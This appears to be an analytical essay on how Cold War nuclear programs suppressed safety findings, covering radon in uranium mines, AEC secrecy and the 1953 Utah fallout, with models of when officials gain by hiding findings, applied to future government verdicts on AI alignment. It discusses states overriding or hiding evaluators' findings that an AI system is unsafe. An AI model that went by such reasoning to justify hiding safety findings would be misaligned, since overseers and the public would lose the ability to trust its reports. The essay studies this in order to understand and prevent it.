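# Suppression of safety findings inside national-security technology programs, and what it predicts for verdicts on AI alignment

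## What counts as suppressing a safety finding

Governments that develop a technology for defense usually employ the people best placed to discover that it is dangerous. Several times in the twentieth century, officials hid or softened these experts' findings, or went ahead despite them. The two best-known cases are the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested American nuclear weapons from 1947 to 1975 and was also responsible for radiation safety, and the Soviet ministry behind the RBMK, the reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. This history matters for artificial intelligence because a government's technical experts may one day judge an AI system unsafe when that government badly wants it.

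A smaller American case raises most of the difficulties. In 1948 the AEC announced that it would buy all the uranium ore mined, at a guaranteed price, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work on the Colorado Plateau. The ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that collects in unventilated tunnels. The main account of what happened next is *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter in the final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994 to look into the Cold War record. Between 1949 and 1951 US Public Health Service investigators measured the air in the mines and found radon at ten to a thousand times the level acceptable in factories. In January 1951 they told the AEC that these concentrations would probably injure the miners and that ventilation could fix the problem.

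The Public Health Service did not warn the miners it was studying. It had no legal power to enter private mines, and Duncan Holaday, who directed the study, later testified that the owners had let his team in on an oral agreement not to "alarm the miners". Government doctors then spent years examining the men, but a consent form from May 1960 does not mention lung cancer. NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, counts 3,238 white and 757 nonwhite miners in the group, and hundreds of miners died early.

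### Findings, verdicts and what officials do with them

A safety finding is a result, reached by people inside a program or working for it, that the technology is or may be harmful. The radon measurements in the mines were findings. A safety verdict is a formal judgment, drawn from findings, on whether a system is safe enough to operate, deploy or develop further. Officials can avoid having to defy a verdict by never asking for one. The mines never received a clear verdict. The officials who met in January 1951 agreed that operators should reduce radon as far as good ventilation allowed, but thought it "unrealistic" to set a level that operators had to meet.

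Suppression means knowingly keeping a finding from people who would act on it, or altering it before it reaches them. Holaday's agreement with the owners was suppression of the first kind. The Public Health Service's handling of its 1952 interim report was a subtler case of the second. In May it sent the report, on a "restricted" basis, to officials and mining companies, with an introduction warning of acute conditions that might seriously affect workers' health. The press release a month later began by saying that the study had found no evidence of health damage from radioactivity. That was true but weak evidence of safety, because lung cancer takes ten to twenty years to appear and most of the men had been underground for only a few.

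Override means going ahead despite a verdict that the decision-maker has received and understood. An override may or may not be secret. In 1956 the AEC gave a group of utilities a permit to build a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, despite the reservations of its own panel of outside reactor experts. People outside the agency were able to contest the permit, and *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the acrimonious quarrel that followed between the AEC and its overseers in Congress.

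Neglect is the failure to follow up a finding whose importance nobody grasped, with no intent to hide it. Dates often help distinguish it from suppression. Miners in the Erzgebirge, on the border of Germany and what is now the Czech Republic, had been dying of lung cancer at very high rates since at least the nineteenth century, but in the 1940s a careful scientist could still doubt that radon was the cause, because the calculated dose to the lung looked too small. In 1951 William Bale and John Harley showed that radon's decay products cling to dust and lodge in the lung, and the estimated dose rose 76-fold. Inaction in 1946 might pass for neglect, although ACHRE doubted it, since no respected scientist disputed the European deaths and the first radon readings in American mines were higher than the European ones. By 1956 inaction could no longer pass for neglect. In January of that year an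 AEC physician told the agency's medical advisers that the tentative decision was to "sit tight" and see what the states did.

The remaining category is legitimate secrecy, which means withholding details that would help an adversary while still telling the people at risk that the danger exists. According to ACHRE, citizens whose government puts them at risk can reasonably expect to hear about the risks beforehand and the consequences afterwards.

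### Who knew, who needed to know, and why were they not told?

Those three questions classify most cases. The people who "needed to know" are those who could have acted on the finding, such as a worker who might quit, a regulator who might require ventilation, or a minister who might stop the program. The third question is about officials' reason at the time, and the best evidence of it is what they wrote to one another before anyone sued them.

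Officials at the Public Health Service, the AEC and the state health departments knew about the danger in the mines, and so did the companies. The interim report that circulated among them in 1952 included an account of European miners who "die in the prime of life", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona noted in *Begay v. United States* (1984), the miners' lawsuit. The miners needed to know, but nobody told them because the investigators would have lost access to the mines. It is hard to see how the Soviet Union could have used the information. This was therefore suppression, but not a kind peculiar to military programs. Holaday said that agreements not to warn workers in exchange for access were routine in industrial surveys and went back decades.

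Some invented cases show how the answers can differ.

Suppose a navy stores a toxic missile propellant outside a port town. It classifies the formula and the quantity, which a rival could use to estimate the missile's range. It also tells the residents and the fire brigade that the depot holds a poisonous gas, what a leak smells like, and how far to run. The navy is keeping a real secret, but it is not suppressing a safety finding, because the people at risk have the information they need.

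Suppose army doctors find that a new radar is clouding its operators' eyes. The program office tells the units that there are "no confirmed injuries", on the ground that the study is not yet final, but writes in an internal note that a warning would delay delivery. This is suppression even if nothing was classified, because the office knew about the finding and withheld it from operators who needed it in order to protect the schedule.

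In a final example, an inspector at a munitions plant logs hairline cracks in a valve as ordinary wear. Everyone entitled to see the log receives it, but nobody understands what the cracks mean, and the valve bursts two years later. This is neglect, but it would be an override if a safety board had understood the cracks and declared the valve unfit, and the plant director had read the ruling and kept the line running.

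Officials who withhold a safety finding seldom give "schedule" as the reason in a memo; they cite "national security", and some of them mean it. Records from the first year of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) are unusually frank about the reasons for secrecy. In December 1946, according to the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's records, a senior doctor from the wartime bomb project recommended releasing a report on plutonium in two human subjects because it would disclose nothing beyond what the rules already allowed. Officials of the new agency soon reversed him. A memo of April 1947, which the Deseret News printed in *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), told officials to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". That September, the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed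 marking as confidential all documents that gave information on known public health hazards. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) concluded that AEC officials cited public relations and liability among themselves while declaring in public that secrecy should go no further than national security required.

The definition of legitimate secrecy has to rest on what an adversary would learn from the disclosure, regardless of how the public would react. In a footnote, ACHRE raised the defense that some of these officials may have believed bad publicity itself endangered national security, and they may well have. But if that belief were enough to make secrecy legitimate, no weapons program could ever count as suppressing a finding, because every embarrassing finding weakens the program a little.

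Neither the presence nor the absence of a classification stamp reliably shows whether a safety finding was suppressed. From 1951, a presidential order limited classification to matters of national security, except for information that statutes already protected. ACHRE found that at about the same time, officials were telling participants in discussions of military medical research that the information was not classified but that they should still keep it from the press and public.

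### What makes a program a national-security program

Asbestos and tobacco companies also hid hazards, but a state program differs from a company first in its strategic stakes. These are what the state expects to lose in security, standing or alliance support if the program slows or stops. American planners in the late 1940s wanted a domestic supply of uranium because most of their uranium came from the Belgian Congo. Civilian work can have strategic stakes too. In 1953 the AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned that if the Soviet Union won the race to build nuclear power stations, "power hungry countries" would drift toward it.

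The other two features are classified evidence, which outsiders cannot check, and a single body that both promotes and regulates the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had both by law.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and charged it with both making atomic bombs and setting standards "to protect health and to minimize danger from explosion". The Act established divisions for research, production, engineering and military application, but none for health. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* added a third job, promoting commercial nuclear power to the extent consistent with defense and with public health and safety, and made the contribution to defense the "paramount objective". Walker and Wellock, who wrote as historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, judge that these jobs proved incompatible within one agency,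 and that the AEC gradually damaged its credibility on safety by putting its military and promotional duties first. In 1955, for example, Commissioner Willard Libby thought the great hazard was a technology "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The dual mandate did not lead to the same outcome in every case. Beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs, was poisoning workers and neighbors of the plants that processed it, and in 1948 the AEC's New York office began to insist on exposure limits in those plants. ACHRE reports that nobody developed beryllium disease after the limits took effect. When Merril Eisenbud of the same office recommended similar conditions for the uranium mines, AEC headquarters replied that it had no legal authority there. The 1946 Act gave that argument some support, since its safety provisions concern fissionable material and its byproducts, while its rules on ore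 concern supply. But the AEC was the main or only buyer of both beryllium and uranium, and could have written safety conditions into its contracts. Instead it moved uranium purchasing from New York to Washington, and by Eisenbud's account the head of the New York office and many of the staff quit over the move. ACHRE attributes the difference to the fact that beryllium killed people quickly and newspapers reported the deaths.

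The 1946 Act also created Restricted Data, a category of secret with no parallel in American law. It covers all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power, except what the Commission decides can be published. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* why people call such data "born secret" or "born classified". Ordinary information is classified only after an official decides it needs protecting, but Restricted Data is controlled from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private citizen with no government connection. The government decides only whether to release it.

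Ordinary classification leaves a record of the decision, with a date and usually a name. Under the Atomic Energy Act, secrecy is the default, and a finding can stay hidden without anyone having chosen to hide it, which makes suppression harder to detect. The Act's definition of restricted data doesn't mention health, so much depends on how officials interpret it. Both the mix of isotopes in bomb debris and the radiation level in a schoolyard are arguably data on the use of a weapon, although the first can reveal how the bomb was built and the second reveals almost nothing about that.

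In the Soviet Union, a single secret ministry, named Medium Machine Building to disguise what it did, ran the nuclear weapons complex from 1953 and oversaw the design of the RBMK, a descendant of the reactors that made plutonium for bombs. A different ministry operated the Chernobyl plant, so any warning about the reactor's weaknesses had to get past secrecy rules to reach its operators. The country had no dedicated state inspectorate for nuclear safety until 1983, six years after the first Chernobyl unit started up. American law required the AEC to keep Congress "currently informed", but no outside body in the Soviet system had a comparable right to information.

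### Doses, and the route through milk

The American fallout dispute is largely about doses, in units that scientists have since replaced. The roentgen measures how strongly X-rays or gamma rays ionize the air, and a survey meter carried through a town gives readings in roentgens. The rad measures the energy that tissue absorbs. One rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram, and a hundred rads make one gray, the modern unit. A roentgen of gamma rays gives soft tissue slightly less than one rad, so the two are often interchangeable in documents from the 1950s.

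That habit does little harm for external dose, which comes from radioactive material outside the body, but it misleads badly for internal dose, which comes from material that people breathe in or swallow, such as the radon products in the miners' lungs. External exposure stops when a person walks away, but material inside the body keeps irradiating it until the material decays or the body gets rid of it, and some elements collect in one organ. A meter reading of the surroundings measures neither effect.

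Iodine-131 is the most important example. Nuclear explosions produce large amounts of it, and it has a half-life of eight days. It settles on pasture, where a cow grazes many square meters of grass a day, and within a day or two it is in her milk. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs iodine to make hormones and absorbs the radioactive kind as readily as the ordinary kind. Most of the gamma rays from iodine-131 escape the gland, but its beta particles travel only a millimeter or two in tissue, so they deliver nearly all of the gland's dose.

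Children fare worse because dose is energy divided by mass. An adult's thyroid weighs about 20 grams and a one-year-old's about 2, so one microcurie of iodine-131 lodged in the gland delivers a total of roughly 5 rads to the adult and 50 to the infant. Small children also tend to drink more fresh milk. Protection is inexpensive. Farmers can put cows on stored feed, and families can use powdered milk for a couple of months, by which time less than 1 percent of the iodine remains. So when fallout crosses dairy country, farmers and parents need to know within days.

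### Alignment verdicts

An alignment verdict is a safety verdict on whether an AI system reliably pursues the aims its developers intend and stays within its authorized scope. Evaluators can't measure this directly, so they test the system and infer how it will behave elsewhere. A test failure that alarms them can seem to a minister to matter little outside the laboratory.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that developers should release the most advanced models only when the government can assure the public that they are "aligned and safe", under a licensing scheme like those for aircraft, drugs and reactors. They also examine a plan to classify AI research, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, though they don't say it should come first. They expect both measures to strengthen American competitiveness by keeping valuable research from rivals. With both in place, one government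 would judge whether models are safe, hold the secret evidence and have a strategic interest in the verdict, which is close to the AEC's position. One difference is that the courts would probably have a say, since Mark and Scher expect judges to presume a ban on publishing research unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

A state could have serious reasons for setting an alignment verdict aside. If a rival is close behind, delay does harm now, while the harm that the evaluators fear is uncertain and may come late, as lung cancer was in 1951. Officials may think the evaluators too cautious, want the system for defense, or believe a flawed system is better in their hands than in a rival's. If they go ahead and imply that the system passed, they are suppressing the verdict. If they state their reasons and go ahead, they are overriding it openly,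 and legislators can fight the decision as Congress fought the Lake Erie permit.

Some secrecy is legitimate here as well. The exact inputs that made a system misbehave could help an attacker, and an evaluator can withhold them while still reporting that the system failed. But even that report is useful to a rival, who learns from it that the other side's program is in trouble. A report of bad air in a uranium mine would not have been useful in this way, so officials who prefer silence about AI failures have a better answer to the third question than the AEC ever had.

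## Why high stakes make hiding a finding pay

A simple model shows when officials gain by hiding a safety finding. Suppose a state program gains V by going ahead, which causes harm H with probability p. The program bears only a share a of that harm, and other people bear the rest. Managers who count only the program's own gains and losses go ahead when V > paH and stop when p rises above V/(aH).

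Suppose the gain V is 10 and the harm H is 100. A decision-maker who received the whole gain and bore all the harm would stop the program if p, the probability of harm, exceeded 10/100, or 0.10. Managers whose program bears a quarter of the harm would stop only above 10/25, or 0.40. If the experts put p at 0.05, the managers can safely publish the finding, since even someone who counted all the harm would let them continue. At 0.50, the managers would stop on their own. Between 0.10 and 0.40, a legislature or court that counted all the harm would halt a program its managers want to continue, so the managers benefit from hiding the finding. At p = 0.30, the program's expected share of the harm is 7.5, so the managers gain 2.5 on net by keeping quiet, while the expected harm to everyone is 30.

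If V doubles to 20, the thresholds become 0.20 and 0.80, and the range in which managers gain by hiding the finding widens from 0.30 to 0.60. At p = 0.30, their net gain from silence rises from 2.5 to 12.5, so an expected loss of 5 from exposure would no longer deter them.

The range is widest at V = 25, where the program would go ahead even if the harm were certain. Above that, a higher V only raises the threshold of people who count all the harm, so the range narrows. At V = 100 they too would accept certain harm, and the managers would have nothing to hide from them. The model therefore predicts the most concealment in programs that a state values highly but could survive without.

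Most programs of this kind bear only part of the harm they cause, so a is below one. *The IAEA Solution*, an analysis of technological competition between states, starts by observing that new technologies often bring private benefits and widely spread risks. Uranium miners, for example, got lung cancer producing ore for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Secrecy can also lower a, because people who don't know what made them ill can't sue. The 1947 AEC memo that told officials to classify papers likely to "result in legal suits" had that effect, whatever else its author intended. If hiding the finding cuts the program's share from a quarter to a tenth, its threshold at V = 10 rises from 0.40 to 1, and its managers will go ahead however bad the finding is.

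### How far silence should reassure

Outsiders can draw conclusions from a program's silence. Suppose they think a system has a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw, the program's tests catch such a flaw 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, and the program has announced nothing.

If the managers publish every finding, hearing nothing about a system is evidence that it is sound. Of 100 such systems, 70 are sound and 30 are flawed, and the tests catch 24 of the flawed ones. The public hears nothing about the other 76 systems, of which 6, or about 8 percent, are flawed. If the managers withhold nine findings in ten, the public hears about only 2.4 flawed systems on average. Of the 97.6 it hears nothing about, 27.6 are flawed, or about 28 percent, which is barely lower than the 30 percent chance outsiders started with.

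| Share of findings withheld | Chance of a flaw after silence, if tests catch 80% | Chance of a flaw after silence, if tests catch all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0% |
| Half | 20% | 18% |
| Nine in ten | 28% | 28% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

Better tests hardly help outsiders when the results stay hidden. If an agency published everything, perfect tests would remove all doubt about a system with no reported flaws, but where findings are hidden they would lower the 28 percent figure by only half a point. A weak test has much the same effect as concealment. The Public Health Service's reassuring 1952 press release rested on such a test, done too early for lung cancer to show. If a test catches only one flaw in twenty, the chance of a flaw is still 29 percent when a perfectly honest agency reports none. Outsiders therefore need to know both how good the tests are and how often managers publish,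 and a classified program can keep both from them.

Suppose that a serious flaw leads to the harm three times in ten. Before any testing, p is 0.09, just under the 0.10 at which people who count all the harm would stop a program with V = 10. A published finding would raise p to 0.30, where the managers want to continue and everyone else wants them to stop. If the managers withhold nine findings in ten and publish nothing about this program, p is about 0.085. Outsiders who know about the withholding will still let the program go ahead because p remains below their threshold, so concealment can work without reassuring anybody. Among 100 such programs, full publication leads to about two disasters and 90 percent withholding to about eight.

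Reputation matters more when outsiders start out suspicious. If they put the chance of a flaw at 40 percent, p starts at 0.12 and they would stop an untested program. Silence from an agency they trust to publish everything lowers p to about 0.035, so they let the program continue. Silence from an agency they know withholds nine findings in ten lowers p only to 0.114, so they stop it. An agency with a reputation for candor therefore gains the most from hiding a finding, for as long as that reputation lasts. The AEC lost its credibility only gradually, so it could rely on it for years.

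### When can outsiders assume the worst?

Two economists argued in 1981 that this sort of concealment should fail. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that could hold zero to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can decline to give it, and buyers know that he has counted. If he leaves the label blank, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If he writes "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six. Since buyers assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this "unraveling" because the seller with the best box discloses first, then the seller with the next best does so to avoid being grouped with those below him, and so on down to the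 empty box.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker, such as a buyer or a regulator. If showing the data costs nothing, a decision-maker who can detect any withholding assumes that the missing data are very unfavorable, so the interested party does best to show everything.

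Whether a safety program can hide a finding depends mainly on whether outsiders know the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings. A safety finding is comparable if releasing it would alarm the public without helping an adversary. One of Dye's answers, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarizes it, is that a manager may have no evidence and be unable to prove that, so a manager who does have evidence can pretend to have none.

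The apple example shows how much this uncertainty protects sellers who hide a low count. Suppose buyers think there is an even chance that a seller has never counted, and they pay for the number of apples they expect. Out of 100 sellers, 50 have not counted, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Sellers who have counted reveal their number only if it is higher than buyers expect from a silent seller. That expectation settles at about 41 apples. About 21 sellers know they have fewer than that and keep quiet. Their boxes average about 21 apples, which brings the average for all 71 silent sellers to about 41. A silent seller with an empty box therefore gets paid for 41 apples. Even if buyers are 90 percent sure that a seller has counted, anyone who has counted fewer than about 24 apples still hides the number.

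Secrecy law puts outsiders in the position of these buyers. Because weapons data was "born secret", a citizen who heard nothing about fallout in his town could not tell whether the AEC had measured it and kept the result secret, or had never measured it. Nor could the AEC easily have proved that it had made no measurement without opening its files.

Secrecy also stops sound programs from disclosing evidence that they are safe, and unraveling depends on that disclosure. A weapons laboratory may be unable to prove that its design is safe without revealing the design. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) sums up the standard result that when disclosure is costly, senders whose news falls below some threshold keep quiet, and full unraveling fails. But according to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), the costs must be large enough to offset what the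 sender would gain by disclosing. Publishing a radiation reading from a schoolyard would barely harm a state's security, so if parents know that somebody took one and officials won't release it, they can reasonably assume the worst.

A minister deciding on a program usually has only two or three options, whereas apple buyers can adjust their price with every apple. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies decision-makers who choose among a few actions, including policymakers, and notes earlier findings that this can prevent full unraveling. In the example above, outsiders make the same decision for every value of p below 0.10, so a little extra suspicion doesn't change it. A licensing system reverses the default by refusing every application that lacks proof of safety, so silence gains the applicant nothing and Milgrom's result nearly holds. That requires a regulator with no stake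 in the program, but the AEC judged its own weapons work.

Managers can also avoid a finding by not testing. Economists have studied senders who choose what to learn before choosing what to disclose, and *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces the idea to a 1985 model in which the sender picks either a fully informative test or an uninformative one. With the numbers used here, the untested program is approved at p = 0.09. If a program that must publish its findings tested, it would lose that approval in 24 cases out of 100, and its managers would have gone ahead in all 24. They would rather not test, so a duty to publish needs to be paired with a duty to test.

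### What a rival changes

V has been a fixed number so far, but much of it depends on who else is building the same thing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled n teams racing to build the first advanced AI, and noted that the model also fits other races. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − e if a rival does, where e is "enmity", and 0 if there is a disaster.

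In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, that gives a safety level of 0.5 and an even chance of disaster. The chance of disaster falls to a third when e is 0.75 and to zero when e is 0.5. With five teams and e = 1, it is 80 percent. In the threshold model's terms, enmity raises V, because a state that stops loses the prize and also has to live with a rival who wins it.

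Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended this to races partly decided by luck. They call a race "decisive" when a small lead makes victory likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and its spending on safety fell relative to its spending on performance. If concealment follows the same pattern, managers will be most tempted to hide findings late in a program, when success is in sight and the evidence about safety is probably at its best.

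Emery-Xu and colleagues also use a quantity similar to the share a. In one version of their model, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, so each state keeps only a fraction, γ, of the benefit of its own care. When enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows anyone's capability, the safety that states choose is proportional to γ. They assume, but did not measure, that democracies lose more from a disaster than autocracies do. This assumption implies that a democracy will take less care against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

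A rival also changes what stopping achieves, since the harm may happen anyway. Suppose that if our program stops, the rival will cause the same harm with probability 0.20. Stopping then prevents only the risk above 0.20, and the thresholds for V = 10 become 0.30 and 0.60. The range in which hiding pays is as wide as before, because people who accept the claim about the rival also accept more risk. But the evidence about the rival is usually secret, and outsiders have reason to doubt it. If outsiders ignore the rival and managers don't, the range widens, because outsiders stop at 0.10 and managers at 0.60.

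Managers can be badly wrong about V. In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. By 1961, when the US government learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. An American official weighing a safety finding in 1958 would have used a V inflated by a secret estimate that almost nobody could check.

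Rivalry does not always lead to recklessness. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology.

None of these models includes a safety finding that anyone could hide. The secrets in them are about capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave for later research the case where states choose what to reveal. Their results still bear on one defense of hiding bad news, which is that releasing it would help a rival by showing how far along a program is. They find that open knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer unless the race is highly decisive, in which case two states that learn they are nearly tied cut corners to win. So the defense is weakest early on. The nearest thing to evidence about hiding comes from 43 role-playing games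 in which players acted as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the companies stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. That finding rests on the recollections of three facilitators, and the players had nothing real at stake.

### Where the model breaks down

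Everything above assumes that managers believe their experts. A manager who badly wants a program to succeed may persuade himself that p is 0.05 when his doctors say 0.30. He may then call the finding preliminary or blame a faulty instrument without feeling that he is hiding anything. If he doesn't understand what he has been told, his inaction is closer to neglect. Outsiders can't see the difference. If tests catch 80 percent of flaws and managers sincerely explain away half of those findings, an outsider who hears of no flaw should still put the chance of one at 20 percent, the same as if managers had knowingly hidden half.

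How managers respond to a proposal for more testing can help show whether they really believe the risk is low or are hiding a finding. Managers who believe it expect another study to clear the program, and have little reason to refuse one unless time is short. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Those in charge were in a desperate hurry, but the team still did enough work to show that the danger was improbable, although Teller and some colleagues stayed worried until after the first test in July 1945.

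The model also treats a program as one person, but agencies are divided. The AEC's New York office pressed for safety conditions in the uranium mines and headquarters refused, so the two evidently weighed V and a differently. Division can make a secret harder to keep. If seven offices know about a finding and each has an independent 10 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it gets out that year is about 52 percent. Division can also produce silence that has little to do with strategic stakes. The Public Health Service gained nothing from uranium, and its investigators kept quiet to protect their access to the mines. The threshold model can account for their silence if access replaces V, but the Cold War then explains much less of their behavior.

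Personal blame is a bigger problem for the model than either of these, because an official's own losses have little to do with H. Suppose that reporting a finding will certainly set his career back, a loss of 1. If he keeps quiet and the harm follows, there is a one-in-five chance that somebody traces it to him, a loss of 10. He reports only if p × 0.2 × 10 is more than 1, so p must be above 0.50. The program would do better to stop once p is above 0.40. Between those values he is hiding the finding from his own superiors, who would have acted on it. If the harm is a cancer that appears fifteen years later, and the chance of tracing it to him is one in twenty, he never reports.

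Officials also face more blame the longer they hide a finding. In the threshold model, rising evidence eventually makes the managers stop. But an official who has withheld a finding for five years can't publish it without admitting the delay, and stronger evidence makes the delay look worse. The uranium mines fit this at least loosely, since the AEC did not act as the evidence on radon grew stronger. However, the agency bore so little of the harm that the threshold model alone might have predicted the same thing.

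Before anyone has hidden a finding, fear of blame gives officials a reason to report it. An official who warns his superiors in writing protects himself whatever they decide, and leaves a dated record of what they knew.

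## The 1953 fallout over Utah and the Atomic Energy Commission's inquiry into it

In June 1953 several veterinarians reported to the AEC that radiation had probably helped to kill sheep in southern Utah. The AEC's bomb tests had released the radiation, and the agency would have to answer any claim for the sheep. Ranchers later took the government to court twice, so much of the paperwork from the AEC's inquiry has survived, including letters that their writers probably did not expect a judge to read.

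President Truman approved a test site in the Nevada desert in December 1950. It let the weapons laboratories test devices quickly, without sending scientists to the Pacific, where the Korean War seemed to threaten the existing range. Officials recommended the area because it was "sparsely inhabited". In the spring of 1953, the United States exploded eleven bombs there in a series called Upshot-Knothole.

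### Shot Harry

At about five in the morning on 19 May 1953 the AEC set off a 32-kiloton bomb, code-named Harry, on a 300-foot tower. The wind shifted, and the cloud drifted over St. George, Utah, a town of about 4,500 people some 140 miles away. According to *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (Good, 2016), Frank Butrico, the AEC's radiation monitor there, saw his readings reach a dangerous level at about nine. He called the test site, where an official gave him no clear direction, and then spoke to the mayor while the cloud was passing overhead. By noon Butrico had showered and changed his clothes on the test site's advice, and he later regretted not passing that advice on to the town. That afternoon, after the heaviest fallout had come down, the AEC recommended that everyone stay indoors for three hours.

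Monitors found more than 300 milliroentgens an hour "in and out of cars" in St. George, according to *Cancer Incidence in an Area of Radioactive Fallout* (Johnson 1984). Natural background is roughly a hundredth of a milliroentgen an hour. Radiation from fresh fallout weakens roughly in proportion to t^−1.2, where t is the time since the explosion, so a person who stays outdoors from time t onward receives about 5Rt in total, where R is the reading at time t. If the reading was 0.3 roentgens an hour four hours after the blast, that person would have received about 6 roentgens. Houses would have reduced the dose, perhaps by half for people who spent most of their time inside. The AEC's limit for people living near the site was 3.9 roentgens, so the external dose in St. George was probably close to the limit and may have exceeded it.

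A dose of that size does not make people ill at once. Good writes that some residents caught outside reported burned skin, nausea and lost hair. If fallout caused those symptoms, those people must have been exposed to far more of it than the reading suggests. The estimate also leaves out iodine in milk. Arthur Wolff of the Public Health Service wrote in 1962 that any milk from the Cedar City area, north of St. George, would have had iodine levels in May 1953 comparable to those after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in England. He added, "No one was looking at the internal exposure picture then."

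Butrico had instructions to tell people that radioactivity was "a little above normal" but not harmful. AEC officials arrived the next day to assure residents that the dust could not possibly have hurt them. On 22 May, AEC commissioner Eugene Zuckert told a meeting that "a serious psychological problem has arisen." He said the agency should study alternatives to Nevada because one more unforeseen incident might end testing in the United States. The AEC fired its next bomb on 25 May. It also made a film with St. George residents that included a section titled "Fallout's Nothing to Worry About!"

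### What the veterinarians reported

In the spring of 1953, ranchers had 11,710 sheep grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the test site, and 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died. These figures come from *Bulloch v. United States* (Christensen, 1982), by the federal judge who heard both of the ranchers' cases. The Harry shot can't have caused all of the deaths, because the losses began before it. An earlier shot, Nancy, had dropped fallout on the grazing land on 24 March.

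The first outside veterinarians to see the herds worried that radiation might harm people as well as sheep, and Utah's health director asked the US Public Health Service for help. *Downwind in Utah* (Kichas, 2015) traces the inquiry through the state's records. A joint team from the Public Health Service and the AEC started work on 5 June. By then the dead sheep were gone, so the team had to examine a few survivors that one of the owners had picked out.

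Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian at a Navy radiation laboratory, found radioactivity in the sheep's organs and bone marrow and concluded that radiation was "at least a contributing factor" in the losses. Robert Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, thought the sores on the sheep's faces were identical to burns on cattle near the first atomic test in 1945. He also mentioned an owner who had moved his herd out of the area in February, before the tests, and had seen no such symptoms. This one herd was the only comparison available. Monroe Holmes and Arthur Wolff, both of the Public Health Service, thought that fallout had contributed or might have.

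According to Kichas, the AEC immediately classified the team's reports and did not share them with the ranchers or the county. It then organized a second investigation by people with closer ties to the agency, led by Paul Pearson of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine and two Army veterinarians from the AEC's farm research program at Oak Ridge, Bernard Trum and John Rust. They concentrated on malnutrition and had no contact with the first team. Stephen Brower, the county's agricultural agent, later testified that Pearson had told him the AEC could not risk setting a precedent by paying for the sheep, but might fund a study of the range. Brower was recalling a private conversation, but the AEC did then provide $25,000 for a range study.

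### How the AEC wrote its report

AEC laboratories at Hanford, in Washington State, and Los Alamos also exposed other sheep to radiation and compared their injuries with those in Utah. In October 1953 both teams met at Los Alamos, where an AEC official named Dunning drafted a short statement that the evidence weighed against fallout as a cause. Those present signed it, although Veenstra, Holmes and Thompsett still disagreed. Eight days before the meeting, Pearson had sent Veenstra new estimates of the dose to the sheep's thyroids and asked whether he still blamed radiation. Veenstra replied in December that he had never relied on the thyroid alone, and had also considered the radioactivity in other organs, the sores, and the poor condition of the pregnant ewes.

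The AEC had the dose figures throughout. In a November 1953 staff report, Pearson wrote that gamma exposure where the sheep grazed would not exceed 5 roentgens. Christensen found that other information in the same report, read in context, pointed to between 30 and 100 roentgens and possibly more. Pearson also reported radiation of up to 4 milliroentgens an hour on the backs of surviving sheep, but omitted that it was measured 26 days after exposure. By the −1.2 rule, the same dust would have given about fifty times that reading a day after the explosion. While preparing the fallout maps, an official suggested changing a spot from 10 roentgens to 5 "to be consistent" with the report, although he had readings to support either figure and thought the lower one more reliable.

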